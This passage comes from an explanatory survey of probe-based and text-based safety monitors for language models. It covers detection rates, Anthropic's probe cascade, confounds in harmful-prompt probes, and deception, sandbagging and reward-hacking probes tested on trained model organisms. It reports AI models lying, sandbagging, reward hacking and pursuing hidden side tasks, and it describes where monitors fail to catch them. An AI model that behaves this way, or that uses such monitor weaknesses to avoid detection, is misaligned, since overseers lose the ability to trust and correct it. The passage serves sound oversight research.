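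A developer can avoid the first problem by collecting more harmless conversations, which is easy, but a strict limit on false positives requires many of them. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false positive rate is below 0.05%, a developer would need about 6,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

### Alarms during an answer

A monitor that can stop an answer has to score it while the model is still writing. This creates many chances for a false alarm, since a single high score is enough to trigger one. Guan and colleagues rescored each answer after every 32 characters and set the thresholds using the highest score that each harmless calibration answer reached.

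| Monitor | Harmful answers caught | Typical point of first alarm | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average activation | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Probe, last token | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Probe, rolling | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Probe, attention | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

The fine-tuned text monitor was almost perfect on complete answers but caught little more than half of the harmful ones in this test, so accuracy on complete answers is a poor guide to live monitoring. Qwen3Guard caught the most and raised its alarms earliest. The rolling probe came close with fewer false alarms, but the difference was only three versus ten among 172 harmless answers. Even an early alarm may come too late to stop the harmful part of an answer.

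Guan and colleagues also tested replacing a model's answer with a refusal whenever a monitor raised an alarm. They used a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had lost much of its safety training after further training on ordinary tasks. Without a monitor, it gave harmful answers to 50% of the prompts designed to elicit them. With the rolling probe, that share fell to 4.2%, while the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. Text monitors also reduced harmful answers, so the benefit isn't specific to probes.

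### Agents that use tools

Monitors that read a model's activations sometimes outperform text monitors. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that small classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B beat several text monitors at detecting toxic messages, although some of these classifiers aren't linear. The largest lead for a linear probe over a text monitor comes from work on agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a payment system or a file manager.

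Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, distinguish agents' harmful content, which is visible in a message, from their unsafe tool use, which depends on the context. For example, an agent might pay an invoice that the user only wanted it to review. The payment has the right vendor and amount, so nothing in it looks harmful by itself.

They collected 9,487 records of agents at work from six benchmarks and trained linear probes on the activations that two general-purpose models produced when given these records. For comparison, they ran three existing text monitors, only one of which, AgentDoG, was built for agents.

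The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. A class's F1 score combines precision (the share of cases labeled as that class that belong to it) and recall (the share of cases in that class that the monitor finds). When the two classes are the same size, random guessing scores about 50 out of 100 and always answering "safe" scores about 33.

| Monitor | Probe trained on all six benchmarks | Probe trained on the other five |
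|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |

The first column favors the probes in two ways, one of which is the choice of threshold. On one benchmark, Qwen3Guard flagged less than 1% of unsafe records at its standard settings, although every flag was correct. When Jiao and Anderson chose a separate threshold for each text monitor on each benchmark, AgentDoG rose to 65.5 and Qwen3Guard to 54.4, but the Qwen3-4B probe still led by 15 points.

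Training data matter more. In the first column, the probes had learned from other records in the same benchmarks, with the same format and definition of "unsafe". Without such training data, in the second column, they lost nearly all of their lead. On TraceSafe, one of the six benchmarks, the Qwen3-4B probe fell from 77.5 to 41.7, which is worse than guessing. Versions that combine several probes or layers kept a small lead over AgentDoG, averaging up to 65.7.

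Jiao and Anderson also fine-tuned the two general-purpose models as text monitors on the probes' training data. These models then beat the plain probes by 3.5 and 4.2 points, and the refined probes closed most or all of that gap. A developer with labeled records from the monitored system can therefore get most of the benefit of fine-tuning from a linear probe, with 0.36 hours of training instead of 2.11 for Qwen3-4B. Without such records, the probe is unlikely to do much better than an existing text monitor.

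### What activations add to the text

McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangers can be detected only from activations. A text monitor reads the same words as the monitored model, so any advantage of an activation monitor must come from what the model computes about those words.

Jiao and Anderson tested this with 180 pairs of records that were identical except for the description of the tool the agent used. In one pair, the agent logs into a Twitter account. The safe version describes the tool's two inputs as the username and the password, while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" without explaining which is the password. The text monitors' scores ranked these pairs no better than chance. But a direction computed from the difference of averages ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly from the activations inside the same text monitors, and up to 98% inside general-purpose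 models. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never used, accuracy fell to 54%, so the direction wasn't just detecting a poor description somewhere in the record.

This comparison favors the direction, which came from other pairs with exactly this difference, while the text monitors had no such examples. It still shows that a text monitor can compute a distinction internally and lose it before giving its verdict. The direction for unsafe tool use was also nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful content, and each direction ranked the other kind of pair less accurately. A probe trained on only one kind of harm may therefore miss the other.

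In an experiment by Guan and colleagues, by contrast, most of the information useful for predicting harmful answers was in the model's written reasoning. The experiment used 1,250 responses from a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and the monitors had to predict harmful answers before the model gave them. Text monitors that saw only the prompt did no better than chance. The rolling probe, which used activations for the prompt and the reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.696. Text monitors that could also read the reasoning reached 0.672 and 0.649, and they were better than the probe at telling apart harmful and harmless responses to the same prompt. The probe used activations from Qwen2.5-32B reading the text afterwards, and it might have done better with activations from the model that wrote the reasoning.

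### What a probe costs

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about six orders of magnitude less computation than a text monitor. In Guan and colleagues' test, an activation has 5,120 entries, so a probe's weighted sum takes about 10,000 operations per token, or 4.5 million for an average text of 442 tokens. A text monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 3.4 trillion for a text of similar length. That is about 760,000 times as many as the probe needs.

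A probe that uses many layers needs more computation. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that even a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B would need 377,000 operations per token, about 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion for a text monitor with 4 billion parameters.

These ratios hold only for a probe that reuses the monitored model's activations. Jiao and Anderson's probes instead need a separate model to read the whole record first. The probe on Qwen3-4B took 40 milliseconds per record, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard, and was faster only because it didn't have to write out a verdict.

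Using one model's activations to monitor another model's answers can also reduce accuracy. Guan and colleagues tested their Qwen2.5-32B probes on answers by the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The AUROC of the probe on the average activation fell from 0.982 to 0.844, while the rolling probe still reached 0.962. On answers by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the two probes fell to 0.784 and 0.887, respectively, while the fine-tuned text monitor reached 0.955. The case for a probe is therefore strongest when it can use the activations of the model that wrote the text. A company that uses someone else's model through an online service usually can't access those activations.

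### Anthropic's probe

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe takes a weighted sum over the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and its training method allows for answers that turn harmful partway through. They labeled the training data with a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model. They compared the probe with two smaller text classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of that size.

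Each monitor's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On a test set of about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain weapons information, the probe missed about 1.4%, better than the smaller text classifier and almost as good as the one based on Haiku 4.5. Versions of the probe that used fewer layers missed more.

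The difference in tasks may explain why this looks far better than McKenzie and colleagues' 43% caught at a 1% false positive rate. Help with weapons is a narrow category, and few WildChat conversations are close to it. High stakes are a matter of degree, and the low-stakes texts in McKenzie and colleagues' medical collections are also about medicine. Anthropic's probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so a chemistry student would probably face a false positive rate above 0.1%.

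### Combining the scores

The probe and the text classifiers made different mistakes. On the same exchanges, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku-based classifier's scores was lower than the correlation between the two text classifiers' scores. A weighted average of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier missed fewer attempts than either alone. It also beat the combination of the two text classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute. McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that averaging a probe with a text monitor improved results even when the text monitor was weaker than the probe.

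The gain from averaging two monitors' scores depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors have the same typical size and are uncorrelated, averaging reduces the typical error by about 29%. The reduction is 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and zero if they are identical.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair of classifiers to minimize misses on the test set itself, so the reported results somewhat overstate how well the pairs perform. The effect is probably small for the pair that combines the probe with the Haiku-based classifier, because there was only one number to adjust and equal weights did almost as well.

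### Cascades

A cascade gets most of this benefit while running the text classifier on only some texts. McKenzie and colleagues select the texts whose probe scores rank closest to the median, then average the probe's and classifier's scores for those texts. Using the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of texts in this way gave the same AUROC as using it alone on all of them.

Their rule works because half of their test texts are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the two classes. In a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, the median exchange would be harmless. Sending the 10% nearest the median to the text monitor would mean checking 100,000 exchanges from the middle of the ranking and none of the most suspicious ones at the top. When harm is rare, it makes more sense to send the text monitor every exchange that scores above a threshold.

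Anthropic's cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this:

1. The probe scores the exchange continually as the model writes.
2. If the score stays below a first threshold, the system does nothing more. This was the case for about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too.
4. The system computes a final score and flags the exchange if this is above a second threshold:

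final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The text classifier's score can outweigh the probe's, but only if it is clearly negative. Suppose the second threshold is zero and the probe gives an escalated exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65 and the system flags the exchange. If the classifier gives it −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and the exchange passes.

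Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, the text classifier would receive about 55,000 and the system would flag 500, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

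The system needed about an eighth of the computation of Anthropic's earlier cascade of two text classifiers. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that cascade's computation, and the probe that replaces it adds almost none. The second stage accounted for the other 23%, but it now receives 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, so it needs only about 13% of the earlier cascade's computation (0.23 × 0.55).

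The probe greatly reduced the compute the safeguard needs, but the improvement in refusals is less clear. The safeguard's 0.05% refusal rate is higher than the 0.036% for the cascade of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's first system, but their own version of that system refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

The flag rate is also a poor measure of accuracy. The false positive rate can be at most about 0.05%, since false alarms can't outnumber all alarms, but the flag rate can't be used to work out how many of the 500 flags were correct or how many harmful exchanges were missed. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and their results cover only weapons-related harm.

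Anthropic tested its own system, as Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did with their probes for Gemini. Outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's test because the company doesn't publish Claude's activations. Studies by Guan and colleagues and by Jiao and Anderson, which are independent of Anthropic, support the finding that probes can approach the accuracy of text monitors, but they use open models and far fewer harmless texts than a test at 0.05% would need. None of these error rates is guaranteed to hold against people who try to evade a monitor, which is why McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

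## Does a probe detect the concept or the words that go with it?

A probe can reach high accuracy by detecting a confound, such as a style or vocabulary that the harmful texts in a dataset share and the harmless ones lack. Researchers have found that several probes for harmful requests do this. With deception, it is also often unclear which examples are deceptive, so researchers can't be sure what a probe trained on them has learned.

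### How a probe learns a confound

Suppose every harmful text in a training set is an instruction, such as "Explain how to build a bomb", and every harmless text is a statement, such as "My sister lives in Peru". Suppose also that the model's activations have two entries. The first is 4 for an instruction and 0 for a statement, and the second is 1 for harmful content and 0 for harmless.

The harmful training texts are then all at (4, 1) and the harmless ones at (0, 0). The difference of averages gives the direction (4, 1), and a threshold halfway between the classes gives the score z = 4x₁ + x₂ − 8.5.

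| Text | Kind of text in the training data? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to build a bomb | Yes | (4, 1) | 8.5 |
| My sister lives in Peru | Yes | (0, 0) | −8.5 |
| Explain how to bake bread | No | (4, 0) | 7.5 |
| My bomb still needs a detonator | No | (0, 1) | −7.5 |

The probe is perfect on the training data and on any test set built the same way, but it flags the bread recipe and misses the bomb. The second entry contains the right information, but the probe gives it little weight because phrasing separates the training texts more widely, accounting for 16 of the 17 points between the two classes. Logistic regression would converge on the same direction, since the boundary with the widest margin between two data points is perpendicular to the line that joins them.

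Developers can fix this by adding harmless instructions to the training data. If half of the harmless texts are instructions, logistic regression converges on the direction (0, 1), which does not depend on the phrasing. The difference of averages becomes (2, 1), which still flags the bread recipe, and reaches (0, 1) only when instructions are equally common among harmful and harmless texts. But developers can balance only the properties they think of, and a real activation holds information about thousands of others.

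### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether real probes make this mistake. They trained probes on the activation at each prompt's last token, using public collections of harmful prompts and ordinary requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same collections.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did almost as well on the same collections. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. High accuracy on these collections therefore can't show that the probes detected anything beyond wording, though the classifier's results don't prove that the probes relied on wording.

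The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag these prompts. Across three models and several training sets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. GPT-4o then reworded the innocent prompts so that they no longer shared the form of the harmful ones. The table shows the share of innocent prompts that the probes wrongly flagged before and after the rewording.

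| Model | Source of the prompts | Harmful form kept | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The alarms mostly disappeared when the prompts changed in form but not in meaning, so the form had caused them. Individual words also caused false alarms. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

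When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. But probes trained on other collections of harmful prompts caught at most 43% of them.

Wang and colleagues' experiments support a narrower conclusion than their claim that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. The training data contained no innocent prompts in the harmful form, so a probe was not penalised for detecting the form, as in the invented example. A stronger test would add the innocent versions to the training data as harmless examples and check whether the new probe still flags others like them. McKenzie and colleagues took a step in this direction by removing training texts with telltale words, although the word "emergency" could still change their probe's classification.

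### Removing the telltale words

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme failure in probes for malicious intent. When the researchers removed highly predictive words from the prompts, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which shows that the probes depended heavily on those words. An AUROC below 0.10 means that harmful prompts scored below harmless ones more than 90% of the time. A probe with nothing left to detect would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so the activations still separated the two groups, but the probes ranked them in the wrong order.

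A benchmark's format can also be a confound. Some researchers have used probes to argue that models represent whether they are being evaluated. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated a prompt's purpose from its format and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and didn't generalise to free-form prompts.

There is also evidence that probes can detect more than words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to classify the capabilities a request requires and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B and give the share of requests each method classified correctly on every property tested.

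| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Single words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Short phrases | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's accuracy fell by 34 points, so it relied partly on wording. But the three text methods fell by 45 to 50 points, and the probe's lead over the best of them grew from 8 points to 22. This is evidence against the claim that probes can learn only surface patterns. The task has nothing to do with harm, though, so the result doesn't establish that safety probes behave the same way.

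### Behaviour without written evidence

A probe can also be correct but redundant. If a system prompt tells a model to sandbag (do badly on a test on purpose), a probe that responds to that instruction will detect sandbagging correctly, but so will anyone who reads the prompt. Access to activations matters most when there is no written instruction to read.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

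They also trained model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw) that behave in these ways without ever mentioning the behavior in their outputs.

| Behaviour | AUROC with the written evidence | AUROC on model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The probe did no better than chance at detecting sandbagging in the model organisms, but it still had a weak signal for bias. Part of the drop might come from the organisms' training, which could change how a model represents the behaviour. An organism may also have learned to give worse answers without representing this as sandbagging, in which case a probe would have nothing to detect.

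### What counts as a lie

Deception probes are hard to evaluate because they may detect the words that go with deception rather than deception itself. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research trained linear probes on pairs of examples, with prompts that led the model to be honest in one and dishonest in the other. It reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the share caught fell to 73.2%.

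In one of Apollo's tests, a model acts as a trading bot and receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and a denial counts as deception. The tip is in the transcript, so a text monitor that reads the whole transcript could also catch the lie.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind question whether such a denial is deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The trading bot might just be playing the part it was given. In a similar test, a prompt casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents, and after a breach the president asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story.

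Other apparent lies may come from following instructions. In an early version of one test, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it did so to obstruct the user, which suggests that the answer was not meant to deceive.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make the model drop this identity. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief, the answer "I am Qwen" is a mistake. Otherwise, it could be a performance or a lie. Researchers can only infer the beliefs and goals that distinguish these cases.

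A developer could more easily label an answer as deceptive whenever the prompt asked for a lie, but some labels would be wrong because models don't always comply. In a dataset described in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the model failed to comply in 29% to 41% of the examples, depending on its size. For example, one small model still answered "beaver" when told to lie about which mammal builds a lodge.

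A response can also be labeled deceptive if the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, but it labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. A probe trained on these labels might detect talk about deception and miss deception that the model never writes about, which a text monitor can't catch either.

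### Models trained to lie

Liars' Bench, a collection of lies from several models, defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, which avoids the question of intent. In one of the four subsets described in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), researchers trained models to know a user's gender and keep it secret. A denial counts as a lie because parallel tests show that the model knows the gender. According to Cooney and colleagues, the benchmark's creators found that probes like Apollo's performed close to chance in many settings.

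A poor result like this may mean that the probe missed a lie, or that the model learned to repeat a denial without believing that what it denies is true. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

They therefore trained 13 new models that state their hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. A model with the hidden belief that the user is a woman used the feminine "allée" when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

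Cooney and colleagues compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so chance is 0.5. The detectors that used activations or the model's output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told ordinary models to lie. On the model organisms, Apollo's probe and an earlier detector based on output probabilities fell to about 0.5. A new probe, which reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it lied, reached 0.65. A text monitor with access to the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning reveals their beliefs.

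Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results. To train probes, the researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, built 163,016 transcripts, half of which end with a lie. Most of the lies contradict something stated earlier in the transcript. This makes the labels easy to check, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 1% are wrong. They then tested whether the probes also detect lies that contradict only the model's own beliefs.

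In one test, two model organisms give the same denial of having a hidden goal. The denial is true for one and false for the other, so a text monitor given only the denials can't tell which one is lying. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. This is strong evidence that activations can reveal something that the text doesn't.

The probe was a small transformer that combines activations from many tokens and layers, so the result is weaker evidence for linear monitors. It also doesn't show that a probe is needed. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Over eight model organisms, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Cooney and colleagues had trained seven of the eight models, but the two studies'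 results aren't directly comparable, because Hollinsworth and colleagues removed doubtful cases. They kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't.

Sandbagging was again the hardest case. For a model trained to do badly on maths questions in English and then deny it, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model's sandbagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not believe it sandbags. If so, its denials were mislabelled, and the probe was right to give them low scores.

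They also tested their probes on questions that are politically sensitive in China, which Chinese models often answer falsely. All four types of probe, including a linear one, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which read only the text, so a text monitor that doesn't share the censorship can also detect these falsehoods.

### Deception by agents

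An agent's run provides more evidence than a single answer, since the agent's actions may contradict what it says. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. A language model labeled each step by the task it served, and the monitors were tested on detecting the steps taken after the side task began. On one set of scenarios, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, and the strongest text monitor had 0.977. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe on the largest Qwen model detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than the text monitor Kimi K3.

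The researchers gave the text monitors neither the agents' reasoning nor their system prompts. The agents had received instructions for the side task, and their activations could carry traces of those instructions. Part of the probes' lead may therefore come from information the text monitors lacked. The instructions can't explain the whole lead, because the probes also had to give low scores to steps that the same agents took before starting the side task.

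A linear probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) also had a high AUROC (0.979) for detecting agents that falsify information. It caught 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false positive rate but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts of agents running on Gemini. It had no access to Gemini's internal state, so whatever it detected must have been recoverable from the transcripts.

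### Reasoning that precedes an unsafe answer

Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden beliefs by having a probe predict what a model will do next, since they can check the prediction against the model's actual behavior. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to models that write out their reasoning before answering. A linear probe used the activations from the reasoning to predict whether the answer would be safe. The benchmarks' automated judges provided the labels by assessing the answers.

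The table gives F1 scores for safe answers from one model with 7 billion parameters.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier (ModernBERT) | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Random guessing at the training rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

In a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't. Judging from interviews, they seemed to have learned irrelevant cues from the examples, such as the length of the reasoning, so confounds can mislead people as well as probes.

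The text monitors had difficulty because the model's reasoning often didn't match its answer. A model could write that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't help, then help anyway. The probe read the model's activations just before the answer, and these may contain information about the answer that isn't in the written reasoning.

The probe's advantage depends on the measure and the model. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. On StrongReject, a text classifier beat the probe on this measure for two other models, by 61.1 to 54.2 for one and slightly for the other. The probe's lead was also smaller in Guan and colleagues' similar experiment, perhaps because that probe used a different model's activations.

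### Reward hacking

An agent reward hacks when it scores well without doing the task properly, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models, describes probes for this behaviour in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three agent benchmarks.

The researchers computed a direction from the difference between the model's average activations on simple invented code examples. To find out what it represented, they looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about computers whose makers optimise them for speed tests instead of actual use. Another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither resembles the code that produced the direction, so the direction probably isn't just a marker of a coding style. But both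 texts are about gaming a measure, and a direction for the topic of cheating could respond to them without detecting cheating by the model itself. Testing the direction on an agent that inspects a test file for good reasons, or warns its user about a loophole, would be a better check.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise beyond their training data and catch cases that text monitors miss even when they have access to the model's reasoning. That would be an important advantage, but the evidence comes from a vendor's own results. Because the probe and the text monitor disagree about these cases, showing that one is a hack also requires a reliable label from another source.

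### Readable information and used information

Even a probe that detects the right concept may rely on information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, because later layers may not use everything that earlier layers add to the residual stream.

Researchers often try to show that a direction affects a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding or subtracting the direction and checking whether the behaviour changes. An invented example shows why this isn't enough. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the second entry of its activation is above 2. The first entry records a formal tone, which often accompanies harmful requests but has no effect on refusal. A probe trained to predict refusals has learned the direction (3, 1), so its score depends mostly on tone.

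| Operation | Resulting activation | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4) | Yes |
| Steering: subtract the direction three times | (−5, 1) | No |
| Removal: delete the part along the direction | (−0.8, 2.4) | Yes |

The probe detects the refusal, with a score of 16, and steering prevents it. But steering works only because a strong enough push along (3, 1) also changes the second entry. Deleting the part of the activation along that direction leaves most of the second entry, and the model still refuses.

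A researcher has proposed this kind of removal as a routine test for safety probes, in an online forum post that hasn't been peer reviewed. The idea is that if the behaviour continues after the direction is removed, the model didn't need the direction. In the post's experiments on refusal and sycophancy, some directions that passed the detection and steering tests failed this one. The experiments covered only these two behaviours, so we don't know how often other probes would fail.

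The test can also give the wrong answer, because a model may encode the same information along several directions. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly removed the direction that a deception probe had found and looked for another. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. If a model uses many of these directions, removing one may have little effect even though the model was using it.

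*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues for this reason that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. In experiments on small formal tasks, removing one direction caused the full loss of accuracy when a model had to tell whether a count was odd or even. On a task with nested brackets, some early layers required removing several directions. A drop in accuracy after removing a direction is therefore good evidence that the model uses it, but the model may still use the direction if accuracy doesn't drop.

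### Detection without correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a large gap between detecting a behaviour and controlling it. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained linear probes to detect wrong answers, which they call hallucinations. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. Steering each model along its probe's direction, at six strengths, corrected none of the wrong answers.

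This is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems. Roy and colleagues counted a correction only if the steered model gave the right answer, and steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. The smallest model answered just 13% of the questions correctly without steering. If steering had led a model to answer "I don't know", the test would have counted that as a failure, even though it would be useful in practice. They also steered at only one layer and one position, and they acknowledge that a different method might succeed.

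More damaging to the probes is that a simpler detector did better. The probability that a model assigned to its own answer predicted correctness better than the probe did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Pythia-6.9B, its AUROC was 0.761, compared with 0.660 for the probe. The probe's one advantage is that it can raise an alarm before the model has written anything, but its AUROC at that point was only 0.63 for the Qwen model and 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B.

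### When a correlate is enough

A monitor doesn't have to correct behaviour. Cooney and colleagues argue that a lie detector could be useful even if it detects something that only accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. They call this the weak hope. An auditor could combine the detector's output with other evidence, and would want to know about the misbehaviour anyway.

Cooney and colleagues contrast this weak hope with a strong hope, that a detector could support claims such as "this model does not have a hidden goal" with at least 95% confidence. A detector that tracks only a correlate can't support such a claim, because a low score might only mean that the correlate was absent. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far out of reach for current detectors.

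A probe that detects only what correlates with a concept may be good enough for a monitor that passes suspicious cases to a second stage, provided the correlation holds in the traffic it screens. It didn't hold for the probes of Wang and colleagues, which flagged most innocent prompts written in the same form as harmful ones. A developer can look for such failures by testing the probe on matched examples that differ only in the concept, like the tool descriptions that Jiao and Anderson edited, and can add the failures to the training data.

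Evidence that the model uses a direction helps, though monitoring doesn't strictly require it. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector can be expected to generalise only if some consistent mechanism is active whenever a model deceives. If the model needs the information a direction carries to produce a behaviour, there is a reason for the two to stay correlated in new situations. That reason is missing if the direction only tracks the format of a training set.

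Even a probe that detects deception itself may miss a harmful model that isn't lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared a model that conceals its hostile intent with a "fanatic" that sincerely considers its harmful behaviour right. A probe for deceptive intent flagged the liar 96% of the time but the fanatic only 21% of the time, less often than an ordinary honest model (33%). A developer worried about harm would therefore need a separate probe for it.

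## Does a direction keep its meaning when the conversation or the model changes?

Developers usually train a linear monitor once and don't retrain it, but its inputs are activations that depend on the conversation so far and on the model's weights. A long role-play can reverse how a direction separates factual from non-factual answers, and fine-tuning a model often makes an existing probe less accurate. Storing the model's weights at lower precision usually has little effect on the probe's accuracy.

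### A direction for factual answers

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tracked one direction through whole conversations in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They had a language model write yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one to have the opposite answer. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising either word.

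They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They used logistic regression on 90% of the questions to find a direction that separates factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the other 10% for testing.

To follow the direction over a conversation, they computed a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

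The table below gives invented scores for two questions, before and after a conversation about healing crystals.

| Question | True answer, before | False answer, before | True answer, after | False answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a crystal set a broken bone? | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
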